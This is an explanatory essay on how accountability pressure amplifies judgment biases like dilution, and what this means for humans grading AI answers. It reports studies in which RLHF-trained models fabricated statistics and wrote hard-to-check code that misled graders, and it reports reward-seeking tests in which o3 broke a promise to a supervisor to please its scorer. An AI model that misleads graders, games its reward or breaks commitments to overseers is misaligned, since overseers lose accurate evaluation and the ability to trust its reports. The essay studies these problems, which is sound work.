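# Biases that accountability pressure amplifies, and what they imply for people grading AI answers

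## What accountability means in experiments, and what graders of AI answers do

In the psychology of judgment, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to someone else. Auditors have this expectation, as do teachers whose marks a colleague may question. Psychologists have run experiments on accountability since at least the early 1970s. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) searched the literature up to 2016 and counted 266 such experiments.

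Having to explain a judgment improved it in a fair number of these experiments, but in others it strengthened a bias that people already had. At least five biases can grow this way: people let irrelevant detail weaken the effect of good evidence, find an option more appealing when it is next to a worse one or in the middle of the set, avoid unknown odds, drift toward what their audience thinks, and defend what they have already said.

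These findings bear on the work of graders, the people AI developers pay to read the answers that AI models produce and decide which are correct, or which of several is best. A grader's decision is a verdict, which can be a score, a mark of right or wrong, or a choice between answers. It is hard to say whether asking graders to justify their verdicts would stop them from approving an answer that is well presented but wrong, though it seems an obvious way to make them more careful. The effect depends a good deal on what "justify" means in practice.

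### How experimenters make people feel accountable

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, treat accountability as several variables: who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. In a laboratory, the consequences are usually mild. The participants are mostly students, nobody can fire them, and the experimenter has little more than a page of instructions to make them feel accountable.

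Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, used a typical pair of instructions. They asked 160 undergraduates to make a prediction about a stranger from a short description. Before seeing the description, half of the students learned that researchers would interview them afterwards about the kinds of information people use to form impressions, and they signed a form that let the researchers tape the interview. The researchers promised the other half that their answers would be completely confidential and that nobody, not even the experimenter, could trace the answers to them.

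Other experimenters make participants accountable in different ways. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) told unaccountable participants that researchers at another institution would analyze their responses, and had them mark each page with a five-digit number of their own choosing. Accountable participants signed their names and expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) had students in a classroom choose between products such as beers and calculators. Some kept their names off the questionnaire. The others printed their names on it and initialed each page of choices. They read that a booklet would list everybody's choices by last name, that the class would evaluate those choices, and that they might have to justify their own.

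However, people in the control groups are explicitly promised secrecy, which few people ever get at work. These experiments therefore measure the difference between two somewhat artificial conditions, and an ordinary employee is probably somewhere in between.

People also don't always believe they will have to justify their choices. At the end, Simonson asked his students to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they had expected to have to justify their choices to the class. The accountable students averaged 4.20 and the others 2.19, and outside Simonson's own university the manipulation checks were only marginally significant. The accountable group did take longer over the questionnaire (25.7 minutes against 23.0), so there was some pressure, but it was weak. A real supervisor might produce larger or different effects.

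Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that changing one or two words can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand, or friendly curiosity into something like a prosecution. So two studies described as manipulating "accountability" may have put their participants in different situations.

### Being observed, being identifiable, giving reasons, being evaluated

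People who expect to be interviewed about a judgment expect that someone will see it, that it can be connected to their name, that they will have to give reasons for it, and that someone will form an opinion of them. Any one of these expectations might change how people think, and most experiments manipulate all four together.

*Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002) examined the components of accountability separately. Students wrote a one-page opinion essay and then graded it themselves on five dimensions, such as clarity of thinking and logic of argument. People tend to flatter themselves when they grade their own work, and the researchers wanted to know what restrains them.

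In one of their experiments, every student knew that the same reader would receive their essay and the grades they gave themselves. Half would have to defend their grades to that reader in conversation, while the rest would stay anonymous and not have to defend them. The students who had to defend their grades gave themselves an average of 7.71 on an 11-step scale, compared with 9.43 for the anonymous students. Being observed cannot by itself explain the gap, because the reader saw everyone's work.

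The next experiment tested the effects of giving reasons and of being identifiable separately. It had 150 students in three groups of 50, and a few of them skipped the questions used for the last two columns.

| What the students expected | Mean grade for own essay | Thought they would have to justify it | Expected evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| To justify the grades under their own name | 7.21 | 40 of 45 | 38 of 45 |
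| To justify the grades in writing, anonymously | 7.94 | 28 of 49 | 33 of 49 |
| To justify nothing, anonymously | 8.27 | 16 of 44 | 21 of 44 |

Students who gave reasons anonymously graded themselves about as generously as students who gave none; the difference between 7.94 and 8.27 could easily be due to chance. Students who had to put their names to their reasons graded themselves more harshly than both groups. Sedikides and colleagues conclude that being identifiable caused the harsher grading. In a further experiment, they trace this effect to the expectation of being evaluated, which turns people's attention to their own weaknesses.

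One weakness of this result is that 21 of the 49 students in the anonymous-reasons group (third column) did not believe they would have to justify anything, although their instructions said they would. Written reasons may have done little because many of the students never took the demand seriously. Sedikides and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and the differences between the groups remained, but a manipulation that more students believed would have been better. Another weakness is that a student grading her own essay has a motive, vanity, that a grader of AI answers lacks. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that a text box marked "explain your choice" creates much accountability when workers are identified only by a number and nobody seems to read what they write.

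### Why psychologists expected it to reduce bias

By the 1980s many psychologists described people as "cognitive misers", who save effort by relying on simple rules and so make predictable errors. If saving effort causes the errors, making people think harder should reduce them, and accountability seemed a good way to do that. Accountable people who do not know what their audience thinks cannot simply pick the answer it will like. It makes sense for them to look for objections to their own view before stating it, which Tetlock named preemptive self-criticism.

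The early results fitted. Tetlock and Boettger summarize three of them:

- In a legal decision task, accountable people remembered the evidence better and no longer gave extra weight to whatever they had read first (the primacy effect).
- Accountable readers of an essay were less inclined to blame its contents on the writer's character or convictions when the situation had dictated them (overattribution).
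- Accountable people who predicted how others had answered a personality test were more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better (less overconfidence).

Tetlock and Boettger also observe that a person who takes in more of the evidence, and thinks about it in a more complex way, will do better at all of these tasks. But when only one or two facts matter, a person who works hard to use all the evidence may do worse than one who makes less effort.

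### The conditions in the 1999 review

A decade later the findings pointed in every direction, and Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed them to work out when accountability reduces bias, when it does nothing and when it makes bias worse. The circumstances that they found favorable are narrow. People are most likely to think hard and self-critically when they learn, before they form any opinion, that they will answer to an audience

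- whose views they do not know,
- which cares about accuracy,
- which is reasonably well informed,
- which wants to know how they reached the judgment more than it wants a particular result, and
- which has a legitimate reason to ask.

Timing matters because people who must answer for a position to which they already feel committed put most of their mental effort into justifying it, according to Tetlock and colleagues. When people don't know the audience's views, they can't simply agree with them. They have little reason to look for mistakes if the audience doesn't care about accuracy or knows too little to notice errors. Legitimacy matters because people who sense that an audience has no business influencing them may assert their view more strongly or stop trying, according to a passage of the review that Beck quotes in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*. Tetlock told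 Beck that most forms of accountability do not benefit judgment and choice, and that the useful ones require careful engineering.

The list generalizes from many separate experiments, so it suggests favorable conditions more than it gives a tested procedure. It also describes when people think harder, which does not always improve their judgment. Tetlock and Boettger's participants learned of the interview before they saw the evidence and did not know the interviewers' views, but accountability still made one of their biases worse.

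### What a grader does

A grader typically sees a question and one or more answers. If there is one answer, the grader marks it right or wrong or scores it, sometimes using written guidelines or a reference answer. If there are several, the grader picks the best or ranks them. Developers use these verdicts to measure how good a model is and to train it to produce more of what graders approve of. If graders systematically favor a certain kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to produce it.

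Both diagnostic evidence and polish can influence a grader's verdict. Diagnostic evidence, such as a step that does not follow or a total that does not add up, is more likely under one conclusion than under another. Polish covers features that do not make an answer correct, such as fluency, layout, length and a confident tone. Graders may reasonably care about polish when two answers are both right, but it becomes a problem when the better-looking answer is wrong.

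A demand for written reasons can enter this work at several points, and the 1999 conditions suggest that the point matters:

- The instructions may announce it before the grader has read anything, which is the favorable case.
- A comment box may appear only after the grader has clicked on a verdict, so that writing the reasons becomes an exercise in defending the click.
- A reviewer may come back days later about a disputed verdict, and then the grader has both a position and a reputation to protect.

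The audience for a grader's comments also varies. A reviewer who has worked out the problem independently is well informed and cares about accuracy. If a reviewer only checks that the comment is long enough and mentions the guidelines, the grader will soon learn to satisfy those checks. And if the guidelines praise clear structure and full explanations, the grader already knows the audience's views.

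An arithmetic problem illustrates the difficulty. A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed for the whole trip?

Suppose a grader is comparing two answers. The polished one has headings, restates the problem, gives a formula for the average of two speeds, (30 + 60) / 2, and confidently concludes that the car averaged 45 km/h. The plain one reads, in full, "120 km in 3 hours, so 40 km/h."

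The plain answer is right. Average speed is total distance divided by total time. The outward trip takes 60/30 = 2 hours and the return takes 60/60 = 1 hour, so the car covers 120 km in 3 hours:

120 / (2 + 1) = 40 km/h

The car drove equal distances at the two speeds, so it spent twice as long at the slower one, which pulls the average down toward 30 km/h. The formula in the polished answer would be correct if the car had spent equal times at each speed. A grader can catch the mistake without knowing this theory by checking the total time. A 120 km trip at 45 km/h would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, but this one took 3 hours.

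So the only diagnostic evidence is two short divisions, which the plain answer leaves to the grader. Everything else on the screen is polish, and nearly all of it favors 45. A grader who picks 45 can write that the answer is well organized, shows its formula, and explains each step. All of that is true, and a reviewer who did not do the divisions might well accept it. Tetlock and Mellers list a similar effect among the harms of accountability, citing work by Barber and colleagues from 2003 that found accountable people can become more susceptible to reasoning that sounds plausible but is unsound. A grader who justifies the correct verdict has much less to write, only that the trip took three hours.

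## Wrong AI answers that human graders approve

Graders often approve wrong answers even when they aren't asked to justify their verdicts and earn more for correct ones. The best-known evidence is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way of training chatbots. Developers collect human verdicts on a model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the first model over many rounds to raise the scores the reward model gives its answers. Whether an answer is correct affects the training only through the graders' verdicts.

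### The 2024 experiment

Wen and colleagues picked two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a question about it, and two possible answers. It had to choose one answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, 34 on average.

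The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people check a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest official tests.

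Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, graded the reading task, and 10 engineering and computer science students graded the programming task. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The freelancers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the students earned $9 for a correct, fully confident verdict. None of the graders knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

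| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Graders' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, graders ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

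They don't seem to have been careless. The readers used their full three minutes either way, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Before RLHF, the reading model's made-up evidence was sometimes nonsense, and its arguments could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence looked authoritative. In one case, the model backed a wrong answer about open-access journals with fabricated statistics. A grader commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct," which would probably pass as a justification.

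The programs convinced people differently, by being difficult to check rather than polished in the usual sense. They became harder to read, so graders gave up on following the logic and relied on a few tests of their own. One wrong program passed all of the graders' tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems in the training half of the experiment. The software cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens, which they estimate left the model without enough information to answer 86 to 88% of the reading questions. The reward model saw only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right, whether or not they were correct.

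Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full story and a newer base model, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again, the newer model learned very little, so the missing text mattered a lot. The first author of the original experiment told them that human judges in earlier work also lacked the full story. They reply that those judges had other aids. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

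They did not rerun the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback can in principle reward misleading answers. The original experiment is poor evidence about what ordinary RLHF does to a model, but it is still decent evidence about graders. After training had favored answers that sounded right or passed a quick test, people paid for accuracy approved about two thirds of the wrong reading answers and nearly half of the wrong programs. The models are small and old by 2026 standards, so these percentages aren't estimates for current ones.

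### Length and layout in public comparisons

There is much more data on newer models, but most of it concerns which answer people prefer and not which one is correct. It comes largely from arenas such as Chatbot Arena. Their operators turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength, β, and estimates the strengths that best predict who beats whom. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style:

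P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = β_A − β_B + γ·d

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight voters appear to give it. For length, d is the difference in tokens divided by the total. A 20-token difference therefore gives a d of about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Fitting β and γ together gives a ranking in which models get no credit for the features of style that were measured. The version LMSYS (2024) published controlled for length and the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text.

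Length had the largest effect. When style was controlled for, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Other operators have adopted the method. The ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (September 2025) also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied the same approach to 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, with layout, length and language in one formula. An answer had 11% higher odds of winning if it had one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, and 8% higher odds if it was one standard deviation longer. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, 11% higher odds means winning about 53 votes in 100 instead of 50.

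So the effect on any single vote is small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise describes the length bias in human preference data as consistent but modest. But small effects add up over many votes. The full correction moved 36 of the 116 models on Compar:IA by at least ten places.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated how much seven qualities of an AI answer mattered to them and then scored 29,347 answers. On average, they rated the importance of being factual at 88.7 out of 100, just below being helpful. Yet length, layout and the wording of refusals, which weren't in the survey, predicted the scores at least as well as text measures meant to capture the seven qualities, partly because those measures were crude. When the researchers instead measured the qualities using other participants'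 impressions of each model, people did favor the models that seemed strong on what they said they valued.

A vote for the longer or tidier answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Zilinskas and colleagues found that correcting an arena's ranking for layout did not bring it closer to the results of tests with fixed answers. It should have done so if layout only misled voters. The ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, was 0.717 before any correction, 0.703 after correcting for layout and 0.635 after all the corrections. The layout correction lowered the correlation with all seven tests they compared, though each drop could be due to chance. Better models may lay out their answers better. Li and colleagues raise a similar possibility for length, because an answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and more likely to be right.

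An answer's polish can be weak evidence of its quality across all pairs of answers and still mislead graders when the more polished answer is the wrong one. We can't tell from Arena votes how often this happens, because nobody records which answers were correct.

### Experienced lawyers and longer answers

An experiment with lawyers comes closer to isolating length. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practicing lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote answers to 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality. The researchers set these levels by instructing the model to be excellent, good or intermediate in things like precision and depth of analysis. When the lawyers compared two answers, they chose the higher-quality one 66.9% of the time. The higher-quality answer was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs.

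The researchers then had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer. The lawyers now preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

Yang and colleagues separate the two influences by assuming that length helps the excellent answer when it is longer exactly as much as it hurts when it is shorter:

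- Length: (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points
- Everything else: (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points

On this assumption, length accounts for about two thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over guessing. The estimate is rough, because the share that length doesn't explain could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. The longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case some of the lawyers who switched had a good reason. And an "excellent" answer here is one the model was told to make excellent, so it may still have gotten the law wrong. Even so, these lawyers evidently favored length, or something that comes with it, despite their years of practice.

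Detailed criteria did not help lawyers much. Those who scored each answer against an expert checklist ranked the better one higher only 54.2% of the time and spent more than twice as long on each evaluation.

### Why training on approval produces such answers

A little arithmetic shows why training might make wrong answers more convincing. Suppose a share c of a model's answers is correct, and graders approve a share r of the correct answers and a share w of the wrong ones. Then

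approval = c·r + (1 − c)·w

Training can raise approval by making more answers correct or by making wrong answers more convincing. If a model is right half the time, and hasty graders approve 70% of its correct answers and 45% of its wrong ones, total approval is 57.5%. Making the model right 60% of the time raises approval to 60%. If its wrong answers instead become convincing enough that graders approve 55% of them, approval rises to 62.5%, which is twice the gain.

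With careful graders, who approve 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the same two changes raise approval from 50% to 59% and 55% respectively, so training now rewards correctness more. These numbers are invented, and in practice the model may learn one change much more easily than the other, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on anything unusual about the model, such as a plan to deceive anyone.

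Some models adjust their behavior to what they have learned about the person or system that scores them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicates that an automated scorer rewards even numbers, and the model returns 4.

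To measure reward-seeking, researchers train two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the scorer rewards a certain behavior and the company's leadership wants the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. A model that ignores its scorer should follow the leadership's wishes in both cases, while a reward-seeking model should follow the scorer.

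*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the scorer rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the model had become more sensitive to what the scorer rewarded as training went on.

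Højmark and colleagues argue that when the scorer is imperfect, such a model can pursue what looks correct over what is correct. Their scorers were automated, and none of these tests required the model to persuade a human grader of a wrong answer. Applying the result to human graders is therefore an inference, but it seems reasonable because reward models learn from human verdicts and pick up the graders' blind spots.

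### Answers that graders don't check and answers they can't check

Whether graders behave like the hasty ones or the careful ones depends on whether they check, and they may fail to check because they don't try or because they lack the knowledge. Anyone who can divide could have caught the mistake in the average-speed problem, so a grader who approved 45 km/h hadn't checked it. The same grader might have no way to check an answer in advanced physics. Pressure to justify a verdict could plausibly help with the first kind of answer by giving the grader a reason to do the divisions. It can't supply missing knowledge, so a grader who tries harder on an uncheckable answer still has little to judge it by except how polished it is.

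Experts also leave things unchecked. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports observations of ten domain experts evaluating a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. The experts were strict about numbers and technical details, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. The others found wrong citations by accident, if at all.

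In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately had people grade answers they could not check. The graders were high school graduates, and the problems came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict. Each group had 25 people.

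People who saw only the solution accepted 57.3% of the answers, while those who also saw an explanation arguing that the answer was right accepted 66.0%. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but uninformative. That seems a bit too harsh, because their accuracy figures imply that the explanation raised acceptance of correct answers (from 61% to 75%) more than acceptance of wrong ones (from about 53% to 58%). Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 53.8% to 58.3%, but the groups were too small to tell whether this was more than chance. A third group, who read arguments both for and against each answer, accepted only about 47% of the wrong answers and were right 60.4% of the time.

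In medicine, too, some people can check an answer and others can't. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same AI answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The researchers asked only the physicians about medical accuracy and potential harm, and asked the laypeople how easy the answers were to understand and how trustworthy they seemed.

People who can't check answers also have trouble learning which source to distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people tricky two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Students in a pilot study had answered only 47% of them correctly. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently wrong assistant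 persuaded them 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67%. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. An assistant arguing for the truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

A developer who sets a tight time limit, or pays graders by the answer, can make a checkable answer uncheckable in practice. The readers in the 2024 experiment had the whole passage and could in principle have looked up the evidence for any answer, but three minutes was too short to read several thousand words carefully.

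## Irrelevant detail weakens decisive evidence: the dilution experiment

People often let irrelevant information weaken the conclusions they draw from good evidence, which psychologists call the dilution effect. For example, a grader who has found a mistake in an answer might give the mistake less weight because of the answer's headings and confident tone, even though these shouldn't affect a verdict about correctness.

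Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated the dilution effect in 1981 with predictions about students. People who knew only that a student studied 3 or 31 hours a week drew strong conclusions about his grades. When they also learned how many plants he kept, they moderated their predictions, sometimes dramatically. Tetlock and Boettger suspected that accountability would make this worse, because accountable people try to use more of the information they have.

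### Robert's grades and David's risk

The 160 students in the 1989 experiment each read about two people. They predicted the grade point average of Robert, a student, and rated from 1 to 11 how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser.

The descriptions came in four kinds. For a hardworking Robert, they were:

- Diagnostic evidence alone: he studies 31 hours a week.
- The same evidence with irrelevant facts: he is honest and cheerful, plays tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, and has never dated anyone for longer than two months.
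- The same evidence with contradictory evidence: he finds most of his courses boring and dislikes intellectual activities.
- The same evidence with supporting evidence: he finds most of his courses extremely interesting and enjoys intellectual activities.

Other students read that Robert studied only 3 hours a week. David's descriptions followed the same pattern. In one version, the diagnostic evidence was that he had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, and the irrelevant facts included that he had an IQ of 110, had injured his back skiing and liked jokes.

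The instructions warned students that the information might not be useful. They told students who found nothing useful in it to predict a grade average of 3.0, roughly the Berkeley average, or to tick the middle of the scale for David (6).

The experiment only works if students considered the added facts irrelevant. The researchers had 45 other students rate about a hundred facts one at a time, and kept only those that at least 80% judged to be of no value. They then asked 15 students about the chosen facts as a set, in case a combination such as honesty and tennis seemed informative when neither fact did alone. Another 40 students checked that the facts were not seen as signs of an average grade, which would have made a prediction near 3.0 reasonable. The facts passed both checks. This establishes what students believed about the facts, not whether cheerful people actually get better grades.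 But it is enough to show an inconsistency, because students judged the facts worthless and yet let them change their predictions when they came with other evidence.

Each combination of accountability, kind of description and direction of the evidence (31 hours or 3) had ten students. The direction made no difference to how far predictions were from the average, so the researchers pooled the two directions, leaving 20 students per group. The table gives the average distance from 3.0 for Robert and from 6 for David.

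| Description | Robert, not accountable | Robert, accountable | David, not accountable | David, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic evidence alone | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With contradictory evidence | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

A distance of 0.62 means predicting a grade average of about 3.62 for the Robert who studies 31 hours and 2.38 for the one who studies 3. With irrelevant facts added, such as that Robert plays a bit of tennis, accountable students predicted about 3.11 and 2.89, barely distinguishing a very hardworking student from a very lazy one.

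The irrelevant facts removed 45% of the distance for unaccountable students and 82% for accountable ones. For David, the figures were 38% and 82%.

Accountable students also treated irrelevant facts almost like contradictory evidence (for Robert, the distances were 0.11 and 0.075, respectively). Unaccountable students distinguished more between the two, especially for David, where the distance was 1.45 after irrelevant facts and 0.15 after contradictory evidence. So accountability made people use more information without making them better at telling which information was useful.

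The groups were small, and the extra dilution under accountability was only narrowly significant at the 5% level in both tasks. The same students did both tasks, so David's results aren't an independent replication of Robert's. Small experiments that find an effect also tend to overestimate its size, so it would be unwise to expect accountability to nearly double dilution everywhere.

### Why caution alone doesn't explain it

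Students who expected an interview may have reached the same judgments as the other students but reported milder predictions, because a prediction near the average is rarely embarrassing.

Fear of extreme predictions doesn't explain this, because it would have made accountable students' predictions milder whatever they read. With only the diagnostic evidence, their predictions were about as far from the average as those of unaccountable students, or slightly further. With supporting evidence, they went further still. They put David 3.65 points from the middle of the scale, compared with 2.65 for unaccountable students. The question was whether he abuses children, which would make people who fear extreme predictions especially cautious.

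Expecting an interview made accountable students report slightly less confidence in their predictions (4.39 against 4.71 for Robert), but it didn't make them predict more cautiously in every case.

Accountable students may still have been cautious in a narrower way, moderating their predictions because they wanted to have used everything on the page and not because they found it informative. An interviewer could ask a student who had ignored most of the description, "But what about his social life?" A student who had read only about study hours didn't have to prepare for that question. A grader who has to write a comment for a reviewer would probably reach the same verdict with either motive.

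### Finding meaning in trivia

The students had five minutes to write down their thoughts before each prediction, and these notes suggest that many of the accountable students thought the trivia was informative. One decided that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another took his cheerfulness for superficiality. A third reasoned that someone who plays sports has a lot of energy and should therefore do well.

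Two coders scored the notes from 1 to 7 for complexity. Notes with a single theme, such as that Robert does nothing but study, scored low. Notes that described several sides of him scored higher, and notes that also explained how those sides fitted together scored higher still. Without the irrelevant facts, accountability made no difference to the scores for Robert (1.35 against 1.40). With them, accountable students averaged 2.10 and the others 1.50.

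More complex thinkers also diluted more. Among students who read the irrelevant facts about Robert, complexity and distance from the average had a correlation of −0.46. Among those who read supporting evidence, the correlation was +0.25, though that could be due to chance. Complex thinking seems to have made people more responsive to whatever information they were given, whether or not it was useful.

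But complexity explains only part of accountability's effect. Among readers of the irrelevant facts, the correlation between being accountable and predicting a grade further from the average was −0.36, shrinking to −0.21 when the researchers held complexity constant. For David, it shrank from −0.35 to −0.23. Either the scores measure complexity poorly or accountability also works in some other way, perhaps through the narrower caution described above.

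### The error in numbers

Suppose a grader has no idea whether an answer is correct, so the odds are even, and then notices a flaw that is nine times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by how likely the evidence is if the answer is correct, divided by how likely it is if the answer is wrong:

1/1 × 1/9 = 1/9, or a 10% chance that the answer is correct

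Now the grader notices three features that are equally common in correct and wrong answers. Each one multiplies the odds by 1:

1/9 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/9, which is still 10%

A judge who averages does something else. Taken alone, each irrelevant feature would leave the chance at 50%, so this judge counts it as a vote for 50%:

(10 + 50 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 40%

The mistake is to treat an irrelevant feature as evidence that the chance is about even. The error grows with the number of such features. One raises the judge's estimate from 10% to 30%, three raise it to 40%, and nine raise it to 46%.

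Averaging with equal weights fits one of the 1989 results well. The researchers had selected irrelevant facts in sets of four. If accountable students gave Robert's study hours and each of four irrelevant facts the same weight, they should have kept one fifth of their original distance from the average, or 0.12. They kept 0.11. Unaccountable students kept 0.315, so they must have given the irrelevant facts much less weight. The fit is worse for David. Students had two pieces of diagnostic evidence about him, and equal weights would have left accountable students at 0.85, but they ended up at 0.45. Averaging therefore roughly describes people's judgments, but it is probably not how they actually reach them.

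Tetlock and Boettger, following the 1981 work, prefer an explanation based on similarity. People picture a student who fails, and the more Robert resembles that picture, the more strongly they predict he will fail. If they know only that he studies 3 hours a week, he matches the picture. If they also learn that he plays tennis and tells people he is cheerful, he matches it less, although neither detail makes him more likely to pass.

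If similarity causes dilution, it matters which irrelevant details people get. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue from two experiments that the original details diluted predictions because they made the person a worse fit for the category. Details typical of the category can leave predictions unchanged or even make them more extreme. If people learn that Robert, who studies 3 hours a week, also sleeps until noon, they might be more certain that he will fail, even if sleeping late has nothing to do with grades.

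### Is it reasonable to use everything one is told?

Tetlock and Boettger raise an objection to their own experiment. People expect what others tell them to be relevant, a conversational norm that the philosopher Paul Grice described. A student who learns from a psychologist that Robert plays tennis may reasonably assume that the psychologist had a reason for mentioning it. On this view, the students let irrelevant details affect their judgment because they trusted the experimenter to follow this norm, not because they were biased.

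The accountable students had even more reason to think this way. They expected an interview about the types of information people use to form impressions, which sounds like a hint to use several. Part of the extra dilution may come from this instruction, and asking students to justify the accuracy of their predictions might have produced less of it.

Still, the objection can't cover every case. Dilution also occurs in laboratory tasks with bags of marbles, where researchers can calculate the right answer and any departure from it is clearly an error. Tetlock and Boettger also expect some details to be too irrelevant to cause dilution, because nobody could connect methane storms on Jupiter to Robert's grades.

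Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger (1996) returned to the question of whether dilution is a judgmental bias, a conversational convention, or a bit of both, in an experiment that varied accountability and whether the norm of relevance applied. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (Igou and Bless, 2005) provides the most direct later support for the conversational explanation. It reports the usual dilution when people could assume that the information was relevant, but none when they had been given a reason to doubt this, for instance a warning that some of the information might not matter for the task.

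Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalyzed their data and found at best weak support for their conclusion. He prefers an explanation based on how motivated people are to process the information. Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defended the original conclusion, and Kemmelmeier replied that the objections had no merit. One of Kemmelmeier's arguments is that dilution also occurs outside the laboratory, where often no particular person has chosen the irrelevant information. In an audit, the person supplying it may even be trying to deceive the auditor.

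Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to keep readers from treating the irrelevant facts as coming from the experimenter. In their study, 185 people read a summary of a real Paris court case, in which one man was accused of fatally assaulting another, and estimated the chance that he had done it. Some then read only that the accused had repeatedly threatened the victim. Others also read that he walked with long strides and liked bright clothes. When witnesses supplied the information, the threats alone raised the average estimate from 59% to 66%. With the strides and clothes added, the estimate went from 63% to 61%. Dilution therefore occurred even when the irrelevant facts came from a witness, who might mention such things without thinking them relevant. The experimenters still chose which testimony to include in the summary, though, so a suspicious reader could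 have wondered why they kept the detail about clothes.

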